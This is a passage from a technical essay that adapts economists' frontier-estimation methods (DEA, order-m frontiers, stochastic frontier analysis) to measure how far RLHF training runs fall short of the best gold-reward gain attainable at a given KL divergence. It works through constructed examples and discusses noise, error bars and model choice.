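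An envelope is meaningful only if all the runs share the same axes. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps the penalty strength to draw a "Pareto frontier" for each method. For its own method, DAR, the horizontal axis is a blend of two KL terms, because DAR regularizes towards both the initial policy and the current one. Points on that axis can't share a DEA program with runs whose KL is measured from the initial policy alone. Runs from different base policies also need separate programs, because each base policy has its own $R^*(K)$. Simar and Wilson recommend a separate boundary for each group when a category like this changes what is attainable.

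### Too few runs pull the boundary in, and noise pushes it out

If every measurement is exact, the estimated boundary can never lie above the true one, and it usually lies below because the sample doesn't include the best possible run. Noise pushes the estimate upward because the boundary passes through the highest measured results, which tend to be overestimates.

In a second constructed example, many runs have the same KL divergence, and their true gold gains fall short of the frontier by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows how far the best measured run typically lies from the frontier, with exact measurements and with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2.

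| Number of runs | Median error, exact measurements | Median error, noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| 10 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 20 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| 100 | −0.01 | +0.29 |

With about ten runs, the two biases almost cancel by coincidence. Beyond that, extra runs make the noisy estimate worse, and if the noise is normal, the error grows without limit, though very slowly. With exact data, the error shrinks to zero as runs are added.

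A single measurement error can also change the scores of other runs. Suppose E's true gain in the eight-run example is 2.2 and noise raised the measurement to 2.6. With the correct value, the boundary would run straight from C to G and pass through 2.23 at 8 nats, giving E a score of 0.99. F's score would rise from 0.65 to 0.76 and D's from 0.89 to 0.97, so most of D's apparent inefficiency would come from the error in measuring E.

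*How to Improve the Performances of DEA/FDH Estimators* (Simar, 2003) shows that noise causes an error in the boundary roughly proportional to the noise's standard deviation. In one of his simulations, with 200 observations and noise 40% as variable as the inefficiency, Simar calls the result of ordinary DEA "a catastrophe" at larger inputs. He proposes placing the boundary where the density of observations drops most steeply, instead of at the most extreme observation. For small noise, this reduces the error to the order of the noise's variance. But the method needs at least ten observations near each input level, and it can't handle large noise, because it's impossible to tell from the data alone which part of a high result is luck.

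Language-model researchers can address this problem by measuring finished runs again, an option economists rarely have. They can find the boundary runs with one set of prompts, then score those runs on a fresh set and redraw the boundary with the new scores. If E still gains 2.6 on the new prompts, the gain is real and attainable, even if a lucky random seed produced it. If E falls to 2.2, the first result was partly evaluation noise. Fresh prompts can't correct errors in the gold model itself. The KL estimates should also be checked again, because underestimating a run's KL pushes the boundary out too.

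### Convergence and error bars

For one input and one output, Simar and Wilson report that the FDH error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ and the DEA error in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs with FDH and about 2.8 times as many with DEA. DEA converges faster because it assumes a concave frontier. Adding inputs or outputs slows convergence considerably for both methods.

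These rates hold when measurements are exact and runs are drawn independently from a population where nearly efficient runs are reasonably common. When such runs are rare, convergence is slower. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (2010) gives the FDH rate as $n^{-1/(\beta+2)}$ when the density of observations near the boundary is proportional to distance from the boundary raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs. A sweep in which most settings are poor probably resembles this case. In all cases, the estimate converges to the best result achievable in the population of runs, which need not be $R^*(K)$.

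The bootstrap, the usual way to get error bars without a formula, resamples the data with replacement and repeats the estimate. It fails for boundaries because the spread of the resampled estimates doesn't reflect the error in the original one. A resample of the eight runs includes G about 66% of the time, and whenever it does, the estimated boundary at large budgets is exactly 2.7, the same as the original estimate. No resample can give a higher value, although the true boundary is probably higher.

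Simar and Wilson's solution, from 1998, is to smooth the distribution of inefficiency before drawing from it:

1. Estimate the boundary and the score of every run.
2. Draw new scores from a smoothed version of the distribution of those scores.
3. Place an artificial run at each original KL, as far below the boundary as its new score implies.
4. Draw the boundary of the artificial runs and score the original runs against it.
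5. Repeat many times. The differences between the repeated scores and the original score approximate the difference between the original score and the true one.

When measurements are exact, the estimated boundary is too low, so the original scores are too high on average. The bootstrap estimates this bias and subtracts it, so even runs on the boundary usually get corrected scores below 1.

*Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) describes an R package that runs this procedure with 2,000 repetitions by default. The package uses a fixed amount of smoothing unless the user chooses one of several rules that adapt the amount to the data.

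The 1998 version assumes that inefficiency has the same distribution everywhere along the boundary, which is doubtful for training runs. Runs at 15 nats have had more opportunity to exploit the proxy than runs at 1 nat, so their shortfalls are probably larger and more varied. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2006) developed two bootstraps that let inefficiency depend on the input. One smooths both the data and the estimated boundary, which takes a lot of computation. The other draws subsamples smaller than the original dataset, and its reliability depends heavily on their size.

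None of these methods allows for noise in the measurements. Simar warns that noise invalidates bootstrap inference for DEA and FDH, so the intervals may be both too narrow and in the wrong place. The intervals would also be of little use with only eight runs, since the theory behind them concerns large samples. With so few runs, leaving out each one in turn and reporting how the scores change is more informative. Leaving out E raises D's score to 0.97, which shows that D's score depends mostly on E. Leaving out G raises H's score from 0.81 to 0.85.

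### Testing the convexity assumption

DEA is consistent only if averages of attainable points are also attainable, so Simar and Wilson recommend testing this assumption. The test compares the average FDH score with the average DEA score. If the assumption holds, both averages estimate the same quantity; otherwise, they differ even in large samples.

The two averages have to come from separate runs, because scores from the same runs are too closely related for the usual statistics to work. DEA converges faster, so it gets fewer runs, about 44 out of 200, and FDH gets the other 156. The test also corrects each average for bias, which it estimates by recomputing the scores on half-samples.

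A single random split could give a misleading answer, so the researcher repeats the test on 1,000 or more splits. Under Simar and Wilson's rule for a test at the 5% level, the researcher rejects convexity if more than 5% of the splits have a p-value below 0.0025. The false-rejection rate is then at most 5%, even though the splits overlap.

For gold reward against KL, $R^*(K)$ is concave by definition, so a rejection would probably mean that the runs at middling budgets were poor, or that noise or a bad KL estimate had distorted the boundary. There is already a sign of this in the example's FDH staircase, where D lies below the line from C to E. If those measurements are exact, D can't be on the attainable frontier. The test is more useful where concavity is in doubt, as with single networks of a fixed design or quality measured in Elo points.

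### Order-m frontiers

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2000), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed a boundary that depends less on one extreme result. Instead of the best result in the sample, they use the average best result among $m$ producers drawn at random. Their version concerns the lowest cost of a given output. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* describes the version needed here, which concerns the highest output from a given input.

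To compute it at a KL budget, take the $n$ runs within the budget and sort their gains from $g_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $g_{(n)}$, the highest. The expected best of $m$ draws with replacement is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^m-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^m\right].$$

Six of the eight runs have a KL of at most 8 nats, and their gains are 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.6. With $m=3$, the weights are 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 and 91, each divided by 216, and the expected best is 2.08, compared with an FDH boundary of 2.6 at 8 nats. Relative to the expected best, F scores 0.82 and E scores 1.25. Order-$m$ scores can exceed 1.

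A developer who does three runs of this kind within 8 nats can expect the best of them to gain about 2.08, and would be lucky to get 2.6. With ten runs, the expected best is 2.47. As $m$ grows, the order-$m$ boundary approaches the FDH staircase.

If E's true gain is 2.2, the order-3 benchmark falls from 2.08 to 1.91, less than half as much as the FDH boundary. For a fixed $m$, the order-$m$ benchmark's error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With one input and one output that is no faster than FDH, but the error is normally distributed in large samples, so the ordinary bootstrap works. However, the benchmark estimates the expected best of $m$ runs, which is lower than the boundary FDH estimates.

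The choice of $m$ is partly a matter of judgement. Simar and Wilson suggest computing the boundary for several values and looking for where the share of observations beyond it stops falling quickly. Cazals and colleagues tried this on the labor costs of about 10,000 French post offices. With $m=30$, 27% of the offices had lower costs than the benchmark, and from about $m=50$ the share was stable at roughly 10%. They recommend examining those remaining offices individually because they may be outliers or the result of noise. A developer could similarly re-evaluate the runs that stay above the boundary at large $m$. If the order-$m$ benchmark needs to be concave, Cazals and colleagues suggest applying DEA to the order-$m$ points.

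Order-$m$ boundaries reduce the influence of noise but do not model it. Noise that affects every run still spreads out the measured gains, which raises the expected best of $m$ runs.

### Checkpoints of the same run

Researchers often evaluate a run many times as it trains. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), for example, plots win rates at successive checkpoints for several training settings. Each checkpoint is a policy that someone could deploy, so all of them belong in the data used to estimate the FDH or DEA boundary. A run that ends over-optimized at 18 nats may have produced a very good policy at 6 nats.

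For error bars, however, checkpoints from the same run are not independent observations, because they share a random seed, a proxy and training choices, and neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights. Eight runs with 50 checkpoints each provide 400 points. At the DEA rate, treating these as 400 independent runs would make the estimated error about 14 times smaller than treating them as eight. The effective number of independent runs is somewhere between eight and 400, but probably much closer to eight.

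The safe approach is to treat the whole run as the unit. Simar and Wilson similarly treat a firm's observations in two periods as one pair and assume independence only between firms. For training runs, a subsampling bootstrap should draw whole runs with all their checkpoints, and leave-one-out checks should remove whole runs. An order-$m$ calculation should find each run's best checkpoint within the budget and then draw $m$ runs, not $m$ checkpoints. Methods that need a single point per run can use a checkpoint picked by a rule fixed in advance, such as the last one below 8 nats.

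Picking the best of 50 checkpoints also brings back the noise problem, because the top scorer is likely to be one that happened to do well on the test prompts. Choosing the checkpoint on half the prompts and scoring it on the other half avoids this. Another option is to average over checkpoints. The average is a valid point for DEA because a random mixture of the checkpoints would attain it.

Separate runs may not be independent either. Forty runs against one proxy each have their own random variation from training, but they all share that proxy's errors. To learn how much the boundary would change with a new proxy, a researcher would have to train several proxies on separate sets of comparisons and resample whole groups of runs, one group per proxy.

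## Stochastic frontier analysis: separating inefficiency from noise

Data envelopment analysis treats the whole distance between a run and the frontier as inefficiency. Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) attributes part of that distance to noise, so a lucky run can lie above the frontier. The split depends on assumptions about how noise and inefficiency vary from run to run, and a small sweep rarely provides enough data to test them.

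### The composed-error model

Two teams proposed the model independently: Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, and Meeusen and van den Broeck (1977), in *Efficiency Estimation from Cobb-Douglas Production Functions with Composed Error*. For a training run with KL divergence $K_i$ and measured gold gain $R_i$, it is

$$R_i=f(K_i)+v_i-u_i,\qquad v_i\sim N(0,\sigma_v^2),\qquad u_i\ge 0.$$

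The function $f$ is the frontier, $v$ is symmetric noise and $u$ is inefficiency. Aigner and colleagues gave $u$ a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. Meeusen and van den Broeck used an exponential distribution. Economists usually take logarithms of output, but gold gains can be negative, so this equation uses reward units.

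Only the sum $\varepsilon=v-u$ is observable, and even that requires knowing $f$. Its density comes from multiplying the densities of $v=\varepsilon+u$ and $u$ and then integrating over $u$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(\varepsilon+u)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}=-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(u-\mu_*)^2}{2\sigma_*^2},$$

where $\sigma^2=\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2$, $\mu_*=-\varepsilon\sigma_u^2/\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_*^2=\sigma_v^2\sigma_u^2/\sigma^2$. Integrating over $u\ge0$ leaves

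$$h(\varepsilon)=\frac{2}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_u}{\sigma\,\sigma_v}\right),$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For $n$ independent runs, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\ln L=-n\ln\sigma+\sum_i\ln\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon_i\,\sigma_u}{\sigma\,\sigma_v}\right)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2,\qquad \varepsilon_i=R_i-f(K_i).$$

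Software searches for the $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_v$ and parameters of $f$ that maximize it.

Noise alone would make the residuals symmetric, but inefficiency stretches their lower tail. The method infers $\sigma_u$ from that asymmetry, which is a weak signal. Aigner and colleagues simulated samples of 100 observations with a true intercept of 1 and a true $\sigma_u/\sigma_v$ of 0.83, and the estimates averaged 0.62 and 0.43, respectively. The intercept sets the height of the frontier, so an error in it changes every run's estimated inefficiency.

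A researcher can test for inefficiency by comparing the likelihoods with and without $u$. Because $\sigma_u$ can't be negative, the usual 5% critical value of 3.84 is too strict. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk (2018, *Stochastic Frontier Analysis*) give the correct value as 2.71.

### The inefficiency of a single run

The same algebra shows what a residual reveals about one run. Given $\varepsilon$, the inefficiency $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_*$ and standard deviation $\sigma_*$, cut off below zero. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, proposed its mean as the estimate:

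$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid\varepsilon]=\mu_*+\sigma_*\,\frac{\phi(\mu_*/\sigma_*)}{\Phi(\mu_*/\sigma_*)}.$$

In a constructed example, take $\sigma_v=0.2$ and $\sigma_u=0.4$, measured in standard deviations of the base policy's gold reward. Then $\mu_*=-0.8\,\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_*=0.18$.

| Position relative to the fitted frontier | Expected inefficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 above | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
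| On it | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| 0.2 below | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| 0.5 below | 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.75 |
| 1.0 below | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.15 |

A run 0.5 below the frontier has an expected inefficiency of 0.41, and the remaining 0.09 is the expected effect of bad luck. A run exactly on the frontier still has an expected inefficiency of 0.14. It may have been efficient with average luck, or inefficient with good luck that offset the loss, and because inefficiency can't be negative, the average over these possibilities is above zero.

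The inefficiency estimates are therefore too high for efficient runs and too low for inefficient ones. In the example, a perfectly efficient run gets an estimate of 0.16 on average, while a run with a true inefficiency of 0.8 gets about 0.64.

Adding other runs to the sweep does not narrow these intervals. Schmidt and Sickles (1984) point out in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data* that the variance of $u$ given $\varepsilon$ does not vanish as the sample grows. More runs improve the estimates of $f$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$, but each run still has only one residual.

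The formula also preserves the order of the residuals if every run has equally noisy measurements and the same $\sigma_u$, so a developer who only wants to rank runs can use the residuals from an ordinary regression. SFA is useful for estimating how much a run lost.

### Choosing the frontier function

Since $R^*(K)$ never decreases and is concave, $f$ should have both properties. The simplest candidate is $a\sqrt K$, which starts from zero, as the attainable gain does, and is the shape of the frontier when gold rewards are normal. For sub-Gaussian rewards, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the base policy's rewards, so an estimate of $a$ above 1.41 standard deviations indicates a mistake.

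The hill-shaped formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward are the wrong choice for $f$. If $f$ were the constructed reinforcement-learning curve from the account of training sweeps, a run that gained 0.79 at 100 nats would count as fully efficient, although the same recipe gained 1.79 at 20 nats. A nondecreasing $f$ correctly attributes a shortfall of at least 1.00 to inefficiency, $u$.

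The scale of $u$ must then vary with KL, growing at large budgets because of overoptimization and shrinking at small ones. With normal rewards, a KL budget of $K$ nats limits the change in mean reward to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in either direction, so a policy can't fall more than $2\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ below the frontier. At 0.01 nats that limit is 0.28 standard deviations, but a half-normal distribution with $\sigma_u=0.4$ would put almost half the runs further below the frontier than that.

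Letting $\sigma_u$ depend on $K$ is easy in software, but it makes the frontier harder to identify. If the average loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$ and a sweep has average gains of $0.8\sqrt K$, a frontier of $\sqrt K$ with average losses of $0.2\sqrt K$ fits those average gains as well as a frontier of $1.2\sqrt K$ with average losses of $0.4\sqrt K$. Only the spread and asymmetry of the residuals can distinguish the two frontiers.

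### Causes of inefficiency and shifts of the frontier

Runs also differ in proxy size, preference data and algorithm. A researcher can add such a variable to $f$, so that it shifts the frontier, or model its effect on the size of the inefficiency $u$. Stata's *frontier* command, for instance, accepts explanatory variables for the mean or variance of $u$.

A run's estimated inefficiency can depend on whether we model proxy size as shifting the frontier or as causing inefficiency. Suppose that at one KL divergence, runs with a large proxy gain 1.6 on average and runs with a small proxy gain 1.2, with $\sigma_v=0.2$ and $\sigma_u=0.4$ for the large-proxy runs. The large-proxy runs have an average inefficiency of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_u=0.32$, so their frontier is at 1.92. If proxy size shifts the frontier, the small-proxy frontier is at 1.52 and both groups fall short of their frontiers by 0.32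 on average. If proxy size causes inefficiency, both groups share the frontier at 1.92 and the small-proxy runs fall short of it by 0.72 on average.

The second treatment is right for the attainable frontier because the definition of $R^*(K)$ does not include the proxy, the preference data or the algorithm. These can therefore affect only how far a run falls short of the frontier.

A developer who can't buy more comparisons may still want to know the best result possible with the existing ones. Preference data then belongs in $f$, which becomes a frontier for that amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived a theoretical version of this frontier, a ceiling for a limited number of comparisons. Both analyses are valid, but a run with a low inefficiency score against the second frontier may still be far from $R^*(K)$.

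The data are of only limited help in making this choice. If a small proxy increased $\sigma_u$ enough to produce an average loss of 0.72, the residuals of the small-proxy runs would have a standard deviation of 0.58. If it lowered every result by 0.4, the standard deviation would be 0.31, the same as for the other group. An equal spread in the two groups therefore favours a shift as a statistical description. But a flaw that lowers every small-proxy result by 0.4 still causes a loss relative to $R^*(K)$. SFA detects inefficiency through its variation and absorbs any loss common to all runs into the frontier.

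With many candidate variables, the specification of $f$ is itself uncertain. Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, notes that efficiency scores depend on that specification, and averages over all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ variables, weighting each by how well it explains the data. These weights can indicate whether proxy size predicts gold reward, but they can't settle whether a developer should treat proxy size as a fixed constraint.

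### Wrongly skewed residuals

If $u$ is half-normal, the residuals should have negative skewness, meaning a longer lower tail. Sometimes a sample has positive skewness instead. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma_u$ is then typically zero, so the fitted frontier becomes the ordinary regression curve and every run appears efficient.

The sample skewness often has the wrong sign. In the constructed example, the true skewness is −0.45, and a normal approximation gives a roughly 20% chance of the wrong sign with 20 runs, 12% with 40 and 3% with 100. When inefficiency is small relative to noise, the sign can be wrong even in large samples. Papadopoulos and Parmeter (2023), in *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis*, cite a simulation with $\sigma_u/\sigma_v=0.71$ in which 22% of samples of 1,000 observations had the wrong sign.

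Papadopoulos and Parmeter also describe a 1992 study of 1,318 industry samples from five countries, 27% of which had the problem. Yet all 117 published papers in a 2007 review had the expected sign. They conclude that researchers have been dropping samples with the problem without reporting them. Published inefficiency estimates are therefore a selected set and a poor guide to what a developer's first sweep will look like.

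Economists disagree about what to do when the residuals' skewness has the wrong sign. Kumbhakar and colleagues treat it as ordinary sampling error and object to changing the model until it disappears, because doing so biases the final estimates. Feng, Horrace and Wu, in *Wrong Skewness and Finite Sample Correction in Parametric Stochastic Frontier Models*, keep the model but force the residuals to have negative skewness. Papadopoulos and Parmeter reply that the sign may reflect how inefficiency is actually distributed. In a heavily protected market, for example, most firms may be inefficient and only a few efficient, which reverses the skewness.

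A training sweep can easily resemble that market. Suppose three quarters of the runs lose 0.8 to a bad setting and the rest lose nothing. Because most of the runs are bad, the skewness is positive, so the standard model estimates zero inefficiency and puts the frontier at the average, 0.6 too low. Forcing the skewness to be negative would not fix this.

In training, a better remedy is to measure the noise separately. If repeated measurements show that $\sigma_v^2$ is 0.04, and the residual variance is 0.098, then the variance of $u$ is the difference, 0.058, whatever the sign of the skewness. If $u$ is half-normal, this gives $\sigma_u=0.4$. The subtraction assumes that $f$ has the right shape, since any misfit would also count as inefficiency.

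### Repeated evaluations, repeated seeds and panel models

Scoring a finished policy on fresh prompts reveals evaluation noise. Retraining the same recipe with another random seed also reveals luck in training. Suppose evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 0.16 and seed luck has one of 0.12, which combine to a total of 0.2. Re-evaluating one policy many times still leaves the 0.12 of seed luck in its average score. Training with five seeds and evaluating each resulting policy once reduces the total noise in their average to 0.09. For a recipe whose average lies on the frontier, the expected inefficiency then falls from 0.14 to 0.07.

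Luck from the random seed is noise when judging a training recipe, but not when judging the policy it produced. If all runs use the same test prompts, they share part of the evaluation error. This shared error mostly cancels when runs are compared, but it shifts the whole fitted frontier up or down.

Economists call repeated observations of the same units a panel. Let $i$ number the recipes and $s$ the seeds:

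$$R_{is}=f(K_{is})-u_i+v_{is}.$$

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise without assuming anything about the distribution of $u$. The simplest version treats the recipe with the highest average as efficient and measures the others against it. This gives only relative inefficiency, and choosing the highest of several noisy averages overstates the benchmark, as in data envelopment analysis.

If $s$ numbers the checkpoints of one run instead of seeds, the lasting term $u_i$ also contains seed luck, however many checkpoints there are.

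A panel model can also mistake lasting differences in circumstances for inefficiency. *Panel Stochastic Frontier Models with Latent Group Structures* (Tomioka, Yang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by sorting firms into groups, each with its own frontier slopes and noise variance. The method estimates a separate regression for each firm, clusters the estimates, and then pools the data to estimate the inefficiency distribution. Applied to large US banks, it found evidence that frontiers differ between groups.

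Base policy is an obvious way to group training runs, so no clustering is needed. Hidden groups could matter when developers don't disclose their recipes. However, Tomioka and colleagues don't group the constant and the inefficiency term the same way as the slopes, and their method doesn't distinguish a constant loss shared by a whole group from a lower frontier.

### StoNED and SFMA

Stochastic Non-smooth Envelopment of Data (StoNED) combines the shape constraints of data envelopment analysis (DEA) with the noise term of SFA. It first fits the nondecreasing concave curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, then uses the residuals to estimate $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$, and finally raises the curve by the average inefficiency. If the first step required the curve to lie on or above every observation, it would reproduce the DEA boundary at the observed points.

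The method doesn't require a formula such as $a\sqrt K$, but it determines the curve's shape before it estimates inefficiency. When losses grow with KL, the average curve is flatter than the frontier, so raising it by a constant leaves it too flat.

Stochastic frontier meta-analysis (SFMA), which Zheng, Worku and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, estimates the frontier $f$, the noise and the inefficiency together. It represents $f$ with splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and constrains the slope to be nonnegative and nonincreasing. It accepts a known standard error $s_i$ for each observation and estimates the variance $\gamma$ of the remaining noise and the parameter $\sigma_u$ of the half-normal inefficiency.

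This suits training runs, because the scores on individual prompts provide a standard error for each run's average. Zheng and colleagues estimate the inefficiency of a run with residual $\varepsilon_i$ by the most likely value,

$$\hat u_i=\max\left\{0,\;-\frac{\sigma_u^2}{s_i^2+\gamma+\sigma_u^2}\,\varepsilon_i\right\}.$$

With $\sigma_u=0.4$ and $\gamma=0$, a run 0.5 below the frontier has an estimated inefficiency of 0.47 if its standard error is 0.1, but only 0.25 if it is 0.4. Ranking runs by estimated inefficiency can therefore give a different order from ranking them by residual. The estimate for a run on the frontier is 0, compared with 0.14 from the conditional mean, so anyone comparing published scores should check which formula produced them.

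Known standard errors account only for evaluation noise. Separating random variation across seeds from inefficiency still depends on the skewness of the residuals, unless $\gamma$ can be estimated from repeated seeds.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which a third of the observations were much noisier than the rest. They report errors of 0.002 for SFMA, about 0.015 for StoNED, 0.017 for ordinary SFA and 1.09 for DEA. They label these root-mean-square errors, but the figures seem to be squared, because in another simulation, where the outliers were 7 units too high, DEA's reported error of 62.5 makes sense only as a square. The root-mean-square errors would then be about 0.04, 0.12, 0.13 and 1.04. The ranking is believable, although the simulated data followed SFMA's assumptions.

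SFMA can also discard the worst-fitting observations, in a proportion the user chooses. This worked extremely well in the simulation with outliers, but Zheng and colleagues had set the proportion to 12.5%, the true share of outliers. On World Bank data for life expectancy and national income, SFMA ignored a group of implausible points that the Bank later corrected. In a training sweep, the worst-fitting point may be the best run, so re-evaluating it is safer than discarding it automatically.

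### KL is an outcome of training

All these models require KL to be unrelated to both noise and inefficiency, apart from any dependence they include explicitly. But KL is an outcome of training, and drift in badly tuned runs can heavily bias the estimated slope. Suppose the frontier is $\sqrt K$, good recipes settle at 1 nat and average 0.1 below the frontier, and bad ones drift to 9 nats and average 1 below it. The average gains are then 0.9 and 2.0, so a regression on $\sqrt K$ gives a slope of 0.55, about half the true slope of 1.

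The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes KL but has no other connection to gold reward. A developer could create one by assigning the KL penalty coefficient to runs at random. Corrected two-stage least squares, as Kumbhakar and colleagues describe it, would first predict $\sqrt K$ from the assigned penalty and then regress the gold gain on the prediction. It would use the variance and skewness of the residuals to estimate $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_u$, then raise the curve by the average inefficiency. The method still fails if the skewness has the wrong sign.

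Random assignment guarantees that the penalty is unrelated to the seed, the test prompts and the rest of the recipe, but not that the penalty affects gold reward only through KL. Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment supports the second condition, at least for their settings. A penalty weak enough to make training unstable would violate it.

Proxy error causes a more basic problem. When a weaker penalty lets KL grow, the frontier rises, but the loss from optimizing the wrong score usually grows too. The instrumented estimate combines both effects, so it gives the slope of the recipe's own curve. On the constructed reinforcement-learning curve, penalties that take runs to 20 and 64 nats would give a slope of about −0.13 per unit of $\sqrt K$. That is correct for this recipe, but the slope of $R^*(K)$ can't be negative.

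A randomized penalty is therefore a valid instrument for the frontier only if the average shortfall doesn't change with the penalty. This is most plausible in an experiment that trains directly on the gold reward, which removes proxy error, and uses only penalties at which the optimizer works equally well. Randomizing the number of training steps as well would help check this. If the two instruments give clearly different slopes, at least one of them affects gold reward in some other way.

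Haschka proposed a method in 2024 that needs no instrument and allows skewness of either sign. It models the dependence between KL and the combined error with a Gaussian copula, a formula that links variables without restricting their individual distributions. This replaces an experiment with an assumption about the form of the dependence. Developers need this assumption less than economists do because they can easily randomize penalties in small runs.

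### How much misspecification a conclusion survives

The half-normal distribution is popular partly because its likelihood is convenient. Suppose a researcher instead uses an exponential distribution for $u$ in the constructed example, keeping the noise, the variance of $u$ and the average gain the same. The average inefficiency falls from 0.32 to 0.24, which lowers the frontier by 0.08. The estimated inefficiency falls from 0.41 to 0.30 for the run 0.5 below the original frontier, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for the run on that frontier.

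Rankings are less sensitive to the choice of distribution. Kumbhakar and colleagues describe analyses of 123 US electricity generators under four distributions, where rank correlations between the resulting scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Average inefficiency also differed little in that case. Makieła prefers the exponential distribution because it may separate inefficiency from noise more reliably than the half-normal, but that isn't evidence that training losses follow an exponential distribution.

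In *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, Acerenza and Rosas (2026) ask how wrong the assumed distributions can be before a conclusion fails. They let the true density of the inefficiency term $u$ differ from the assumed density by at most $c$ at any point, and they let the density of the noise differ by at most $b$. For each pair $(c,b)$, they compute a lower bound on a producer's efficiency. The breakdown frontier consists of the pairs at which this bound only just supports the conclusion.

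They applied this to 43 rice farms in the Philippines, observed over eight years. At the median residual, the estimated efficiency was 0.835. The conclusion that efficiency was at least 0.70 held for errors of up to 0.128 in the noise density when the inefficiency distribution was exactly right, and up to 0.043 when $c$ was 0.10. For a threshold of 0.80, the largest allowable error was 0.028 in the first case and zero in the second.

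Acerenza and Rosas also report that the conclusion "at least 0.835" fails if the assumptions are even slightly wrong, and they treat this as a finding about their application. The same would be true of any dataset, because the lower bound equals the estimate when the assumptions hold exactly and falls with any relaxation.

The same bounds apply to inefficiency in reward units. The run 0.5 below the frontier has an expected inefficiency of 0.41. If the noise density may be wrong by up to a tenth of its peak, the expected inefficiency is at least 0.28. If the density of $u$ may also be wrong by a tenth of its peak, the bound falls to 0.18. This still supports a claim that the run's expected loss is at least 0.1, but a claim of at least 0.3 is unsupported once the noise density may be wrong by that much.

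Anyone repeating the calculation should use the paper's closed formula for the denominator of the lower bound, because the integral that defines it is infinite when both densities are relaxed. The formula still gives a valid bound because the true density of $u$ integrates to 1.

The method keeps the fitted frontier fixed, so it accounts for errors in dividing a residual but not errors in the residual itself. Switching to the exponential distribution moved the frontier by 0.08 in the constructed example, and a wrong shape for $f$ or a biased slope could move it further. A developer can check how much this matters by refitting the frontier under each plausible distribution and shape, then repeating the breakdown calculation for each fit.

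## Dividing a run's shortfall into KL limit, proxy error, training and noise

Stochastic frontier analysis compares a run only with other runs, so it can't detect a loss that all of them share. Samples from the base policy can reveal such a loss, because we can use them to estimate how much reward a perfect optimizer would reach. By combining both kinds of evidence at one KL budget, we can divide a run's shortfall into parts with different causes and remedies.

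### Four levels at 8 nats

Let $P(K)$ be the highest gold reward that an exact optimizer of the proxy reaches at any KL divergence up to $K$, and let $B(K)$ be the best-practice frontier. The shortfall of a run with gold reward $g$ is then

$$R^*(K)-g=\underbrace{R^*(K)-P(K)}_{\text{proxy gap}}+\underbrace{P(K)-B(K)}_{\text{training gap}}+\underbrace{B(K)-g}_{\text{run gap}}.$$

Run F, one of the eight constructed runs, gained 1.7 standard deviations of gold reward at 8 nats. If gold rewards are normal, the attainable gain there is 4.0. Suppose all eight runs used the same proxy and that optimizing it exactly would gain 3.0, as it would if the proxy had independent normal errors and a correlation of 0.75 with the gold reward. Run E, with a gain of 2.6, sets the best-practice frontier.

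| Level | Gold gain at 8 nats | Gap to the next level | Causes of the gap | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable frontier | 4.0 | 1.0 (proxy gap) | Errors in the proxy | More or better preference data |
| Exact optimizer of the proxy | 3.0 | 0.4 (training gap) | Weaknesses shared by all the trained runs | A better algorithm |
| Best trained run, E | 2.6 | 0.9 (run gap) | F's settings, its random seed, evaluation noise | Better tuning, and more evaluation to measure the noise |
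| Run F | 1.7 | | | |

The KL limit accounts for none of the 2.3 that F lost, because that loss is measured from the frontier, which the limit determines. Raising the budget to 12.5 nats would lift the frontier from 4.0 to 5.0, but F's developer could in principle gain 2.3 without raising it.

$P(K)$ uses the best point up to $K$ because a run doesn't have to use its whole KL budget. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a showy response, the exact optimizer's gold reward peaks at 0.35 and has dropped to 0.31 at 0.8 nats, where the frontier is 0.77. The proxy gap there is $0.77 - 0.35 = 0.42$. The remaining 0.04 of the shortfall comes from stopping too late, which is a tuning mistake. Avoiding it requires some measurement of gold reward during training.

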